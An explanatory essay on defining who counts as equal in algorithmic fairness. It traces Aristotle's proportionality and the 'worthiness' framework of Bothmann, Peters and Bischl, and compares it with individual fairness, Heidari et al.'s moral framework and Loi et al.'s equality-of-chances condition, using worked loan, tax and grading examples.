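# Deciding when two people count as equal for a decision: worthiness measures in algorithmic fairness

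## Why fairness needs a definition of who is equal

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research about decisions that computers make about people, or help officials and firms make, such as whether to give someone a loan or hold them in jail until trial. Many of the computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers in the field have proposed formulas for measuring how fair a system is. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025), in *What is Fairness?*, object that the people who propose such formulas rarely discuss what fairness is, although philosophers have argued about that for centuries. Their own account starts from one of the oldest answers, that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally, but this answer doesn't specify which people are equals.

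The preprint of the same paper, *What Is Fairness?* (2022), gives the example of two people who share a cake and each get half. This seems fair if nothing else is known about them, but unequal slices could be justified if one of them is starving or did twice the work. If the starving person is the one who did less, someone has to decide whether hunger or effort counts for more. The dispute would be about whether the two people are equal for the purpose of dividing the cake, not about what half a cake is.

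### Aristotle's rule and its missing standard

The rule that equals should be treated equally comes from Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle observed that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. On his account, a just distribution involves at least two people and two shares, and the shares must be in the same ratio as the people. He thought everyone agreed that awards should be "according to merit" but disagreed about what merit was. Supporters of democracy took it to mean the status of a free man, supporters of oligarchy took it to mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy took it to mean excellence.

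The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that every judgement of equality compares things in some respect, and the speaker has to specify which, such as weight or standing before the law. Two people are never equal in every respect, since they at least occupy different places, and things that did not differ at all would be a single thing. Aristotle's rule of treating equals equally therefore needs a standard of comparison. If "equals" means people who are alike in every way, the rule applies to no one, and if it means people who are alike in some way, it applies to every pair. The rule favours one action over another only after someone has named the features that matter, and some critics have called it empty for that reason.

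Aristotle asks in *Politics*, "equality or inequality of what?", and argues that the features that make people equal depend on what is being distributed. If several flute players are equally good, the better-born among them have no claim to better flutes, because birth does not make anyone play better. The best flute should go to the best player, even if that player is far inferior in birth and beauty, and even if birth and beauty are greater goods than skill on the flute. By the same reasoning, height and complexion give nobody a claim to political office, and fast runners should be rewarded for their speed in athletic contests but not in politics.

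Aristotle also denied that a large surplus of one quality could make up for a shortfall in another. He reasoned that if some amount of height could offset some amount of virtue, every good could be measured against every other, which he thought impossible. His argument is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce several features of a person to a single number.

### Two kinds of proportionality

Aristotle described two ways of matching shares to people. In the first, arithmetic proportionality, a person's share does not depend on who they are. *What Is Fairness?* gives the example of a bottle of water, which has the same price for every customer, rich or poor.

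Aristotle's own example is a judge. It makes no difference, he wrote in a later chapter of *Book 5*, whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the other way round, since the law looks only to the injury and "treats the parties as equal". The judge then does a subtraction. Suppose two men had 10 coins each and one cheated the other of 3, so that they now hold 13 and 7. The midpoint is 10, and the judge takes 3 coins from the one and returns them to the other. Neither man's character enters the sum. (The bottle of water is a good illustration of the idea and a doubtful piece of Aristotle. He gave exchange a chapter of its own, and its heading in one edition, which begins *Simple requital is not identical with what is just* (2021), goes on to name proportionate requital as the just principle there.)

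Under geometric proportionality, by contrast, shares follow what each person is due. Suppose one person has the relevant quality in amount X and another has it in amount Y. They should then receive amounts X′ and Y′ of the good such that

X / Y = X′ / Y′

Aristotle mentions business partners who divide a common fund in the ratio of what each put in. If two partners contributed 200 and 100, they split a profit of 90 into 60 and 30. Adding each share to its contribution gives 260 and 130, which is still two to one. For Aristotle, this is the mark of a geometrical proportion, in which adding each share to its person leaves the ratio between the persons unchanged.

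*What Is Fairness?* uses income tax as its geometric example because the tax a person owes depends on their income. Strictly, only a flat rate satisfies Aristotle's equation, which requires twice the tax on twice the income. A progressive scale, on which the rate rises with income, does not keep this ratio, but it still treats people with the same income alike and people with different incomes differently. A modern account of fairness needs only this looser sense of "geometric". Bothmann, Peters and Bischl also use the word "continuous" for the arithmetic case, which may confuse readers who go back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a continuous proportion uses one term twice, as in "A is to B as B is to C". Aristotle notes that it also has four terms if the repeated one is counted twice, but he denies that distributive justice has this form, because no single term can stand for both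 a person and a share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats identical shares for everyone as a special case of proportional shares, in which X and Y are equal. The shop can be described the same way, since all customers have the same standing with respect to the price of water. A single quantity can therefore measure people's standing in both cases. Bothmann and colleagues call it worthiness ("task-specific merit" in later versions of their paper) and compute it from a person's features, only some of which the decision-maker can observe. Two people with the same worthiness for a decision have task-specific equality, however much they differ otherwise.

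"Worthiness" always means worthiness for something, such as a slice of cake or a loan, and a low value does not mean that a person has less worth as a human being. Contemporary political theories start from the equal dignity of all people. This is compatible with unequal shares because, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, treating people as equals, with equal concern and respect, does not require giving them all the same treatment.

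### From recorded features to an action

*What Is Fairness?* works through three decisions. A tax office sets each person's income tax based on income that is already on record. A bank decides whether to lend before anyone can know whether the applicant will repay. A judge decides whether to jail an accused person until the trial without knowing what the person would do while free.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, distinguishes three ways computers can take part in such decisions. Some software applies rules that people have already written, such as income tax rules or an agency's conditions for a benefit. Other software imitates the past judgements of human assessors, such as teachers who grade essays. Machine learning can also find patterns in old records that predict some outcome, and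 the institution then bases its decisions on the predictions. Lending and pretrial release are typical examples.

The bank first records some features of the loan applicant, such as her income, the sum she wants and her past repayments. It enters these into a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of earlier borrowers. The model estimates her chance of default, meaning failure to repay, at perhaps 8 per cent. The bank then applies a rule, such as lending if the chance is below 10 per cent. A more cautious bank with a limit of 5 per cent would reject the same applicant on the same estimate.

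In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) find sources of harm throughout the process, from choosing whom to collect data about and what to measure to using the system's output. A recorded feature can badly misrepresent a person's condition. Barocas and colleagues recount the case of an automated system that assessed who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that a person had none because that person was an amputee. The system's estimate may also go to a human who makes the final decision, and a judge can interpret a risk score in ways its designers did not expect.

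*What Is Fairness?* therefore applies the word "fair" only to actions. Aristotle's rule is about how someone treats people, whereas a model only produces estimates, which are accurate or inaccurate. The two banks above share a model and all its estimates, yet one refuses applicants whom the other accepts, so the model alone cannot make a refusal unfair. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, likewise define fairness for decisions rather than models. Accuracy still matters on this view, because a bank that misjudges who will repay will unintentionally treat equals unequally. Bothmann and colleagues therefore regard predictive performance as a precondition of fairness.

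Much of the field has nevertheless argued about models and their scores. The most famous dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool was fair by its makers' measure, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike can support either side. ProPublica counted defendants as equals if they did not reoffend, while the makers counted them as equals if they had the same score.

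Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues for more than applying the word "fair" to actions instead of models. He agrees that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. But he also asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people for crimes they may commit might be wrong however evenly a court does it. This seems to limit what any definition of equals can achieve, because such a definition governs how one person fares relative to another, and a court could treat all its defendants equally badly.

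### Protected attributes and the three normative questions

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, that law or social norms forbid using as a reason to treat someone worse. In terms of Aristotle's rule, two people must not count as unequal only because they differ in a protected attribute.

History largely determines which characteristics deserve this protection. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare race and gender with left-handedness. An employer who rejects all left-handed applicants behaves arbitrarily, but the harm is limited to jobs with that employer. Discrimination by race and gender has limited people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. Children also usually share their parents' race, so they inherit the disadvantages that discrimination has caused their families.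 If handedness came to shape people's lives in the same way, it would deserve protection too.

Bothmann and colleagues stress that unfairness does not require a protected attribute. A bank that lends to one of two applicants with identical prospects and refuses the other treats equals unequally, even if both have the same sex and ethnicity. Protected attributes add a causal problem. If discrimination has lowered someone's income, the lower figure is correct, but a bank that considers income passes the disadvantage on even if it ignores ethnicity.

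Someone has to answer three questions before Aristotle's rule can be applied to a decision. *What Is Fairness?* calls these questions normative, meaning that they concern what ought to be the case and cannot be answered with more data.

1. What is worthiness for this decision? An employer could rank applicants by how well they are likely to perform. As Barocas and colleagues observe, the same employer could just as consistently rank them by how little pay they would accept, and the applicants might think that need should count.
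2. Which attributes are protected? The answer can change with the task. Suresh and Guttag note that a rule against using gender or ethnicity makes sense in hiring and would be a mistake in medicine, where both can help a doctor to understand a patient's symptoms.
3. How does worthiness determine treatment? Two governments may agree that income alone should settle a person's tax and still disagree about whether the rate should climb with it.

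## The worthiness measure and how it produces a decision

*What Is Fairness?* describes a decision about a person in two steps. In the first, the decision-maker combines facts about the person into a single quantity, the person's worthiness for that decision:

w = f(v, z)

The letter v stands for features that the decision-maker can observe at the time, such as the size of the loan an applicant requests. The letter z stands for features that the decision-maker cannot observe, such as whether the applicant will repay. The combining function f turns them into one value. In the second step, a treatment function s turns this value into what the person receives, such as a tax bill or a yes or no:

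t = s(w)

Two people are equal for the decision if and only if they have the same w. The function s takes only w as its input, so equal people always receive the same t.

Both functions are specific to one task. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner et al., 2025), a study of how search engines present male and female professors, gives the example of two people who are equal when they buy a croissant in a bakery but unequal when they pay taxes. Income affects f for the tax office but not for the bakery.

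The first preprint of *What Is Fairness?* appeared in May 2022. The June 2024 version uses "task-specific merit" instead of "worthiness" and m instead of w, but the formula otherwise has the same form. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025) presented the paper at the fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in Eindhoven, and it appeared in the workshop's proceedings with a slightly shorter subtitle than the preprint's.

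### The inputs in three decisions

The tax example needs no unobservable feature z, so v is income and w can be v itself. But f may still need to adjust income. If a tax code subtracts 5,000 from a person's income for each child, a childless person with 40,000 counts as equal to a parent of two with 50,000.

In the loan example, z is the risk of default and v is the size of the loan. A bank could define worthiness by risk alone. But in the appendix to *What Is Fairness?*, the risk a bank accepts can vary with the amount, and a bank with such a policy has to include the amount in f. Suppose two applicants each have an 8 per cent chance of default, and the bank lends 8,000 to one but refuses the other a loan of 15,000. If w were risk alone, the two would have the same w but different treatments, which t = s(w) rules out.

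In the pretrial example, z is what the accused person would do if released. The observable features could include the charge. A judge who accepts more risk from people charged with shoplifting than from people charged with assault would have to include the charge in f, for the same reason the bank has to include the amount. Like the bank, the judge has to replace z with an estimate.

### Three definitions of fair treatment

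The first two definitions in *What Is Fairness?* correspond to Aristotle's two kinds of proportionality, and the third is more general.

- A treatment is arithmetically fair if t = k for everyone, where k is a constant, such as the price of a bottle of water.
- A treatment is geometrically fair if t = k × w, where k is again a constant, such as a flat tax rate.
- A treatment is fair in the general sense if t = s(w) and s is monotonic, meaning that as worthiness rises, the treatment only ever moves in one direction. (The June 2024 preprint calls this "modified fair treatment".)

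A footnote to the third definition allows plateaus, which are stretches where worthiness rises but the treatment stays the same. Many tax codes have one. Suppose the first 10,000 of income is untaxed and income above that is taxed at 20 per cent. People with incomes of 4,000 and 9,000 are on a plateau because both pay nothing. Someone with 30,000 pays 4,000 and someone with 60,000 pays 10,000. Doubling the income multiplies the tax by two and a half, so the code is monotonic but not geometrically fair.

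With plateaus allowed, the third definition includes the other two, because a constant treatment is one long plateau. Oddly, this means a government could declare that income determines how much tax people ought to pay, then charge everyone the same amount, and its treatment would still count as fair.

Monotonicity also doesn't specify whether higher or lower values should be favoured. A bank that lent only to the applicants most likely to default would have a monotonic rule, so someone must also specify that lower risk counts in an applicant's favour. *Meritocracy as an End and as a Means* (Salonia, 2025) includes the direction in a similar framework. Every meritocracy there has a merit criterion, which determines when one person is more meritorious than another, and a reward criterion for each person, which determines when one outcome is more rewarding than another for that person. An allocation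 is meritocratic if more meritorious people are more rewarded.

The merit criterion corresponds to f, and the link between merit and reward corresponds to a rising s. The main difference is that Salonia lets the reward criterion vary from person to person, whereas t is the same quantity for everyone. This could matter for a loan, since a borrower who wants to be out of debt quickly and one who wants low monthly payments may disagree about which of two offers is better.

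### Four applicants and three ways to compare them

Suppose a bank has four applicants and knows each one's true chance of default. It accepts a default risk of up to 0.10 on loans of up to 10,000 and up to 0.05 on larger loans.

| Applicant | Loan requested | Chance of default | Permitted risk minus actual risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 640 |
| B | 15,000 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 1,200 |
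| C | 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 600 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 600 |

One possible f is the permitted risk minus the actual risk. A then has a worthiness of 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and C has 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. They are equally worthy, although C wants two and a half times as much money. D is worthier than both, with 0.04.

Another possible f is the expected loss with a minus sign, since a smaller loss is better. If the bank recovers nothing from people who default, the expected loss is the size of the loan times the chance of default. This is 20,000 × 0.03 = 600 for C and 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 for D, so C and D are equal under this f. A is slightly behind them, with an expected loss of 640.

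If the bank looks only at the chance of default, A and B are equal and nobody else is. The data are the same in all three cases, so f alone determines who is equal.

Expected loss suits a bank that makes thousands of loans and cares about its total losses. The permitted-risk rule is easy to state and to check, but a small change in the loan amount can change worthiness sharply. If D asked for 10,001 instead of 10,000, her permitted risk would drop to 0.05 and her worthiness would fall from 0.04 to −0.01. By contrast, her expected loss would rise only from 600 to 600.06.

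*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) models loan approval much like the permitted-risk rule. The bank calculates a score from the applicant's characteristics, subtracts the approval threshold, and lends if the result is above zero. Only non-sensitive characteristics associated with default risk may affect the result, which rules out gender and race. The formula also includes a random error term, so two applicants with identical characteristics may get different results. The paper calls the outcome the "desert decision" and contrasts it with the bank's actual decision, which may differ because a sensitive attribute influenced it.

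### Yes-or-no decisions treat unequals alike

If the bank lends to everyone whose permitted risk exceeds their actual risk, it accepts A, C and D and refuses B. D has twice A's worthiness but gets the same decision, so the bank treats unequals equally. Every yes-or-no decision has this problem when three people have three different levels of worthiness, because there are only two possible treatments.

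The footnote about plateaus allows such decisions by weakening Aristotle's rule. The half about equals still holds, since it follows from t = s(w) whatever s is. The half about unequals now requires only that a person with lower worthiness not do better than a person with higher worthiness. The bank would violate this if it accepted A and refused D, but it may accept both.

Redefining worthiness can restore the full rule, but it can do so for any decision. For example, let w be 1 for everyone whose permitted risk exceeds their actual risk and 0 for everyone else. A, C and D are then equals and receive equal treatment, while B is unequal and receives different treatment. More generally, whatever s a bank uses, it can define a new worthiness w′ = s(w), so that people receive the same treatment exactly when they have the same w′. The rule therefore constrains a bank only if the bank has a reason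 for its choice of w that is independent of its decisions. A bank that calls A and D equally creditworthy has to explain why D's larger margin is irrelevant without citing its decision to lend to both.

It is also hard to work out f from a bank's decisions. Imagine that one bank lends whenever the expected loss is at most 800. A second bank permits a risk of 800 divided by the size of the loan, which is 0.10 for a loan of 8,000 and 0.04 for a loan of 20,000, and lends whenever the actual risk is no higher than that. If p is the chance of default and L is the size of the loan, then

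p ≤ 800 / L is the same condition as p × L ≤ 800

so the two banks accept and refuse exactly the same people. But they disagree about who is equal. C and D are equal for the first bank because each has an expected loss of 600. For the second bank, which subtracts actual from permitted risk, A and D are equal with 0.02 each and C is behind with 0.01. An auditor who saw every acceptance and refusal could not tell the two measures apart. The difference would show only if the banks used worthiness for something finer, such as setting interest rates or choosing among A, C and D when money is short.

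A threshold can also separate people who are almost equal. If the limit is 10 per cent, an applicant with a risk of 9.9 per cent gets the whole loan and an applicant with 10.1 per cent gets nothing. This is monotonic, since the third definition does not limit how far the treatment may jump. (Definitions based on similarity metrics do limit it, by requiring that people who are close to each other receive similar treatment.)

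### The scale of worthiness

Geometric fairness specifies how large a difference in treatment should be. If one person has twice the worthiness of another, they should receive twice as much. This only makes sense if worthiness is measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful.

A tax office that counts income in cents instead of euros multiplies every w by 100, and it can divide k by 100 to get the same tax bills. Risk is more difficult. A bank could measure worthiness by the probability of repayment or by the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default. Many statistical models calculate in log odds. The two scales contain the same information and put applicants in the same order.

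Probabilities and their log odds have different ratios. C's probability of repayment is 0.97 and A's is 0.92, so if the bank sets credit limits in proportion to probability, C's limit is about 5 per cent higher than A's. Their log odds are about 3.48 and 2.44, so limits proportional to log odds would make C's 42 per cent higher. Someone with an even chance of repaying has log odds of zero and would get no credit, and someone with a 40 per cent chance would get an absurd negative limit.

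The same difficulty arises with temperature, where 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees because the zero of the scale is a convention. The bank likewise chooses the zero of the permitted-risk measure. In the table, D has twice A's worthiness. If the bank raised both of its limits by 0.01 and nothing about the applicants changed, D would have 0.05 and A would have 0.03, so D would be due only five thirds of A's share.

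Sometimes the task itself suggests a scale. Suppose a bank lends 1 euro for a year, wants only to break even, has no other costs and recovers nothing from people who default. If it charges interest at a rate r, it receives 1 + r with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. To break even on average it needs

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1, and therefore r = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of default. A would pay 8.7 per cent interest, D 6.4 per cent and C 3.1 per cent. These rates are geometrically fair if worthiness is the odds of default, but not if it is the probability of default. The bank has a reason to prefer the odds, because rates based on them cover its losses. Whether covering the bank's losses on each borrower makes an interest rate fair is a normative question, and a borrower with a high rate might well say that it doesn't.

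The third definition avoids the problem of scale. If someone replaces w with h(w), where h is any strictly increasing function, such as the change from probabilities to log odds, they can adjust s so that everyone is treated as before, and the adjusted s is still monotonic. Salonia's condition does not depend on a scale either, because it depends only on who has more merit and who gets more reward. However, such definitions do not specify how much more anyone should get. A tax of 1 euro on an income of 10,000 euros and 2 euros on an income of a million would satisfy them.

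### One number or a list of features

A single number for worthiness determines how much of a change in v offsets a change in z. Under expected loss, doubling the loan and halving the risk leaves worthiness unchanged, so C and D come out equal. Under the permitted-risk rule, the size of the loan has no effect up to 10,000, and any larger loan lowers the applicant's worthiness by 0.05.

This may be tolerable for a bank, which can express both features in money, but it is harder for a judge. Suppose one accused person has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a bicycle if released and another has a 2 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. If worthiness depends on expected harm, the two are equal only if the injury is ten times as bad as the theft. A judge who relies on a single w commits to a ratio like this, even if nobody has written it down. Aristotle would have objected to such a ratio,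 as he did to the idea that enough height could make up for a lack of virtue.

The alternative is to keep the features in a list instead of combining them. Two people would then be equal only if they matched on every feature, so no two of the four loan applicants would be equal. One applicant would rank above another if they were at least as good on both features and better on at least one. If smaller loans and lower risks count as better, A ranks above B because A wants less money at the same risk, and D ranks above B because D is better on both features. No other pair has a ranking. Among A, D and C, each larger loan comes with a lower risk, so a bank with enough money for only one of them could not use the list to choose.

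Some rules give a full ranking without letting one feature make up for another. The bank could rank people by risk and use the size of the loan only to break ties, which gives the order C, D, A, B. Even the smallest difference in risk then outweighs any difference in size. By a known result in preference theory, no single number can represent this kind of ranking if both features can take any value within a range, so the bank could not write such a rule as w = f(v, z) with w an ordinary number.

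The bank could instead give each applicant a mark from 0 to 10 for the size of the loan and another for risk, and let w be the lower of the two. An excellent mark for one feature would then not make up for a poor mark for the other. This answers only part of Aristotle's objection, because someone still has to decide that a 6 for size is as good as a 6 for risk.

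## Other formal definitions of who is equal

A worthiness measure gives each person a number and then compares the numbers. Its best-known rival compares people in pairs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They assume that someone can state a distance d(x, y) between any two people for the task at hand, which is close to 0 if the two are alike in the ways that matter and close to 1 if they are very different. The decision-maker gives each person x a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, written Mx, and must satisfy

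D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair, where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output may change as its input changes. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The people who set the distance consider wealth irrelevant, so the applicants are only 0.01 apart. A model that learned from past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

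### Similarity and exact equality

Aristotle's rule barely restricts how these two applicants are treated, because they are not exactly equal. A monotonic treatment function may still give them very different chances, which the Lipschitz condition forbids. The condition also includes exact equality as a special case. If d is 0 between people with the same worthiness and 1 between all others, equals must have equal chances and other pairs are unrestricted, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

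The condition is hard to combine with a threshold. Suppose a bank sets the distance between two applicants at 1 if their risks of default differ by ten percentage points or more, and proportionally lower if they differ by less. Applicants with risks of 9.9 and 10.1 per cent are then 0.02 apart, so the bank is not allowed to accept one and refuse the other. It could hold a lottery in which the chance of a loan falls steadily from 100 per cent at a risk of 5 per cent to zero at a risk of 15 per cent. The two applicants would then have chances of 51 and 49 per cent. But the bank would also refuse one in ten of the applicants with a risk of 6 per cent and accept one in ten of those with a risk of 14 per cent.

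If people's features vary continuously and the bank doesn't use a lottery, it can satisfy the condition only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone, as Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*

Both of these rules pass because the condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so it never requires a decision-maker to treat unequals unequally. Dwork and colleagues rely on the decision-maker's own interests for that. In their framework, a firm chooses whichever rule serves it best among those that satisfy the condition. The distance also doesn't specify who should do better. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two advertisers who could use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other to reach people with poor credit. Ben-David and colleagues consider this missing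 direction a defect, because someone who complains of unfairness has to show who was harmed.

Fleisher uses the missing lower limit to argue that similar treatment cannot be the definition of fairness. In one counterexample, a system advises a college to reject every applicant. In another, designers of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending raise every score by the same large amount. Similar people receive similar treatment in both cases, but everyone could reasonably complain.

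Of these cases, the worthiness measure has trouble only with rejecting everyone, which is a constant treatment and so counts as fair unless we require s to be strictly monotonic. Inflated scores can count as unfair. Bothmann and colleagues call a treatment fair if it equals s(w), and a defendant whose estimated risk is far above the true risk may be treated more harshly than s(w). That treatment is unfair even if every other defendant is also treated more harshly than s(w).

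Ben-David and colleagues might reply that neither case is about fairness. They argue that a decision about one person can be right or wrong on its own, but is fair or unfair only in comparison with decisions about others. If a rejected student later graduates with distinction elsewhere, that shows the first university made a mistake. To show unfairness, the student would need a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. If this is right, Bothmann and colleagues call some decisions unfair when they are only mistaken.

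### Whether worthiness is easier to supply than a distance

Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often supply it. They admit that justifying access to it is "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". Machine learning might help to compare people within one group, but they think that comparisons between groups may need human insight. (Some later researchers try to learn the distance from people's judgements.)

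*What Is Fairness?* quotes this admission and claims an advantage because its own framework only requires people to answer three normative questions that they are "already accustomed to answering" without machine learning. These questions are about worthiness, protected attributes and treatment.

A distance needs a value for each pair of people, so 1,000 applicants require 499,500 distances but only 1,000 worthiness values. In practice someone would write a formula in either case, so the more important difference is what the formula must contain. The general definition of fair treatment uses only the order of people's worthiness, whereas a distance must also specify how far apart any two people are. Anyone with a worthiness measure on a meaningful scale can turn it into a distance by taking the difference between two values. The reverse is not always possible. If three people are each 0.5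 apart from the other two, no three numbers have the same spacing.

The appeal to habit is weaker, because Dwork and colleagues make it as well. They treat the credit scores that lenders already use, and the combinations of grades and test scores that colleges already use, as distances. A credit score is evidence for either side, since, as they say in a footnote, it is one-dimensional and so has an obvious reading as a measure of quality. It is also doubtful that judges are used to saying what makes two defendants equal, since they can decide cases without ever stating f.

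Protected attributes weaken the claim further. When they are present, Bothmann and colleagues define worthiness by what would happen in a fictitious world where those attributes have no effects, and they concede that this moves the complexity to estimating a causal model. The three questions may well be easier to answer for income tax, but for pretrial release, much of the difficulty that Dwork and colleagues place in defining the distance seems to return in estimating w.

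### Features that people answer for

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, divide a person's features into those the person can fairly answer for, such as job experience, and those the person cannot, such as race or perhaps a postcode. They leave the division itself to experts and the public. (Their paper uses w for the first kind and z for the second, so neither letter means what it means in *What Is Fairness?*.)

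From the features a person answers for, they derive an "effort-based utility", which is the benefit the person ought to receive. An example is the salary that an employee's education and experience justify. In the notation of *What Is Fairness?*, this is roughly s(w), the treatment that the person's worthiness calls for. If t is what the person actually receives, the person's advantage is

u = t − s(w)

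Bothmann and colleagues would call the treatment fair only if u is zero for everyone. Heidari and colleagues assume that predictive models will make mistakes, so they ask that the mistakes be distributed evenly. They offer two versions of this condition.

The first definition is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. It requires that among people with the same s(w), u has the same distribution in every group. The second definition comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust if they result from bad luck. It compares people by their rank within their own group, because individuals are not responsible for their group's overall level.

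Suppose people are responsible for their years of education but not for their sex. Alice and Bob have 5 years each, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. Under the Rawlsian condition, Alice and Bob are equals. Under the luck-egalitarian condition, Alice and Ben are equals because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex, and Bob may rank below Alice although they have the same education. Worthiness under the luck-egalitarian condition therefore depends on who else applies. If a woman with 6 years of education joined, Alice would drop to second place among the women though her own features are the same, so f would need other people's features as inputs.

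Equalised odds, one of the field's standard measures, follows from the Rawlsian condition in a few steps. Let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and 0 for one who would not. Let Ŷ be 1 if the bank predicts repayment and lends, and 0 otherwise. Now assume that people are due exactly what their true label Y indicates, so s(w) = Y, and that what they receive is Ŷ. Then

u = Ŷ − Y

A refused applicant who would have repaid has u = −1, an accepted applicant who defaults has u = 1, and everyone else has u = 0. The condition requires u to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same Y. Since Y is constant among those people, this is equivalent to requiring Ŷ to have the same distribution, which is equalised odds. If the bank accepts 80 of 100 women who would repay, it must accept 40 of 50 men who would repay, and the acceptance rates of women and men who would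 default must also match.

Heidari and colleagues derive three other measures in the same way, by changing what people are due and what they receive.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | What a person is due | What a person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Acceptance rates among people with the same true label | True label | Decision |
| Statistical parity | Acceptance rates overall | The same for everyone | Decision |
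| Accuracy parity | Rate of errors | The same for everyone | Error |
| Predictive value parity | How often a given prediction is correct | Predicted label | True label |

The first three are Rawlsian. The last is luck-egalitarian, because it lets the model affect what people are due. Heidari and colleagues use drunk driving to show how a prediction could determine what someone deserves. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, and whether a particular driver crashes is largely luck. On this view, accuracy parity looks worse, because it counts an undeservedly high salary and an undeservedly low one as the same error.

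The derivation shows that anyone who measures fairness by equalised odds has to believe that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. Past injustice can make this false, because a correct label can still reflect discrimination more than anything the person is responsible for.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that measures like equalised odds rest on a reinterpretation of Rawls. He was concerned with people's opportunities to develop their talents from childhood onward, and it is too late to provide those when a bank or an employer makes a decision. Researchers have instead taken his view to mean that the decision itself should depend on talent and motivation, which they assume are equally distributed across groups. Arif Khan and colleagues also argue that mathematical proofs can hide the moral views that people need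 to discuss. That criticism seems misplaced for the derivation above, which is useful mainly because it makes such a view explicit.

### Equal prospects for equally deserving people

In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023), Loi, Herlitz and Heidari replace effort with a "justifier" J, which stands for whatever justifies unequal outcomes in a given case. It could be need, responsibility or desert. G is a person's group, such as race or religion, and U is the benefit or harm that the person receives. A procedure can be fair only if

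E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

for all groups g and g′ and every value j. In words, people who are equal in the justifier must have the same expected benefit whichever group they belong to.

Their example of the problem is a teacher who grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper deserves either an A or a B.

| Students | Papers that deserve an A | Of these, graded A | Papers that deserve a B | Of these, graded A |
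|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 102 | 2 | 201 | 1 |
| Muslim | 201 | 200 | 102 | 100 |

The grades are equally reliable for both groups. Two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has a 2 per cent chance of getting an A, while a Muslim student who writes a B paper has a 98 per cent chance of getting one.

If the quality of the paper is the justifier and the grade is the benefit, the condition amounts to equalised odds, which Loi and colleagues call "separation", and the teacher is unfair. If the decision is the justifier and the later outcome is the benefit, the condition amounts to "sufficiency", which the teacher satisfies. An imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both when the groups differ in how often they deserve an A. Loi and colleagues argue that the choice between them should depend on what justifies inequality in each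 case, and that often neither measure will be right.

Like worthiness, the justifier determines who counts as equal, but the two definitions disagree about when treating individuals unequally is unfair. Suppose a court acquits innocent people born on even dates more often than those born on odd dates. Loi and colleagues would call this unjust but not necessarily unfair, because birthdays do not define a group that matters in social life. Bothmann and colleagues would call it unfair because it treats equals unequally. Loi and colleagues also count any lottery as fair, whatever the justifier is, so their condition does not require a decision-maker to favour the more deserving.

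Proving a violation also takes different evidence under the two definitions. Ben-David and colleagues propose that a definition concerns individuals if any violation can be proved with a small set of people and decisions. Two people with the same worthiness but different treatment would be such a proof, though it may be impossible to obtain when worthiness depends on something unobservable. No pair of students could prove that the teacher violates Loi and colleagues' condition, because that condition concerns averages over whole groups.

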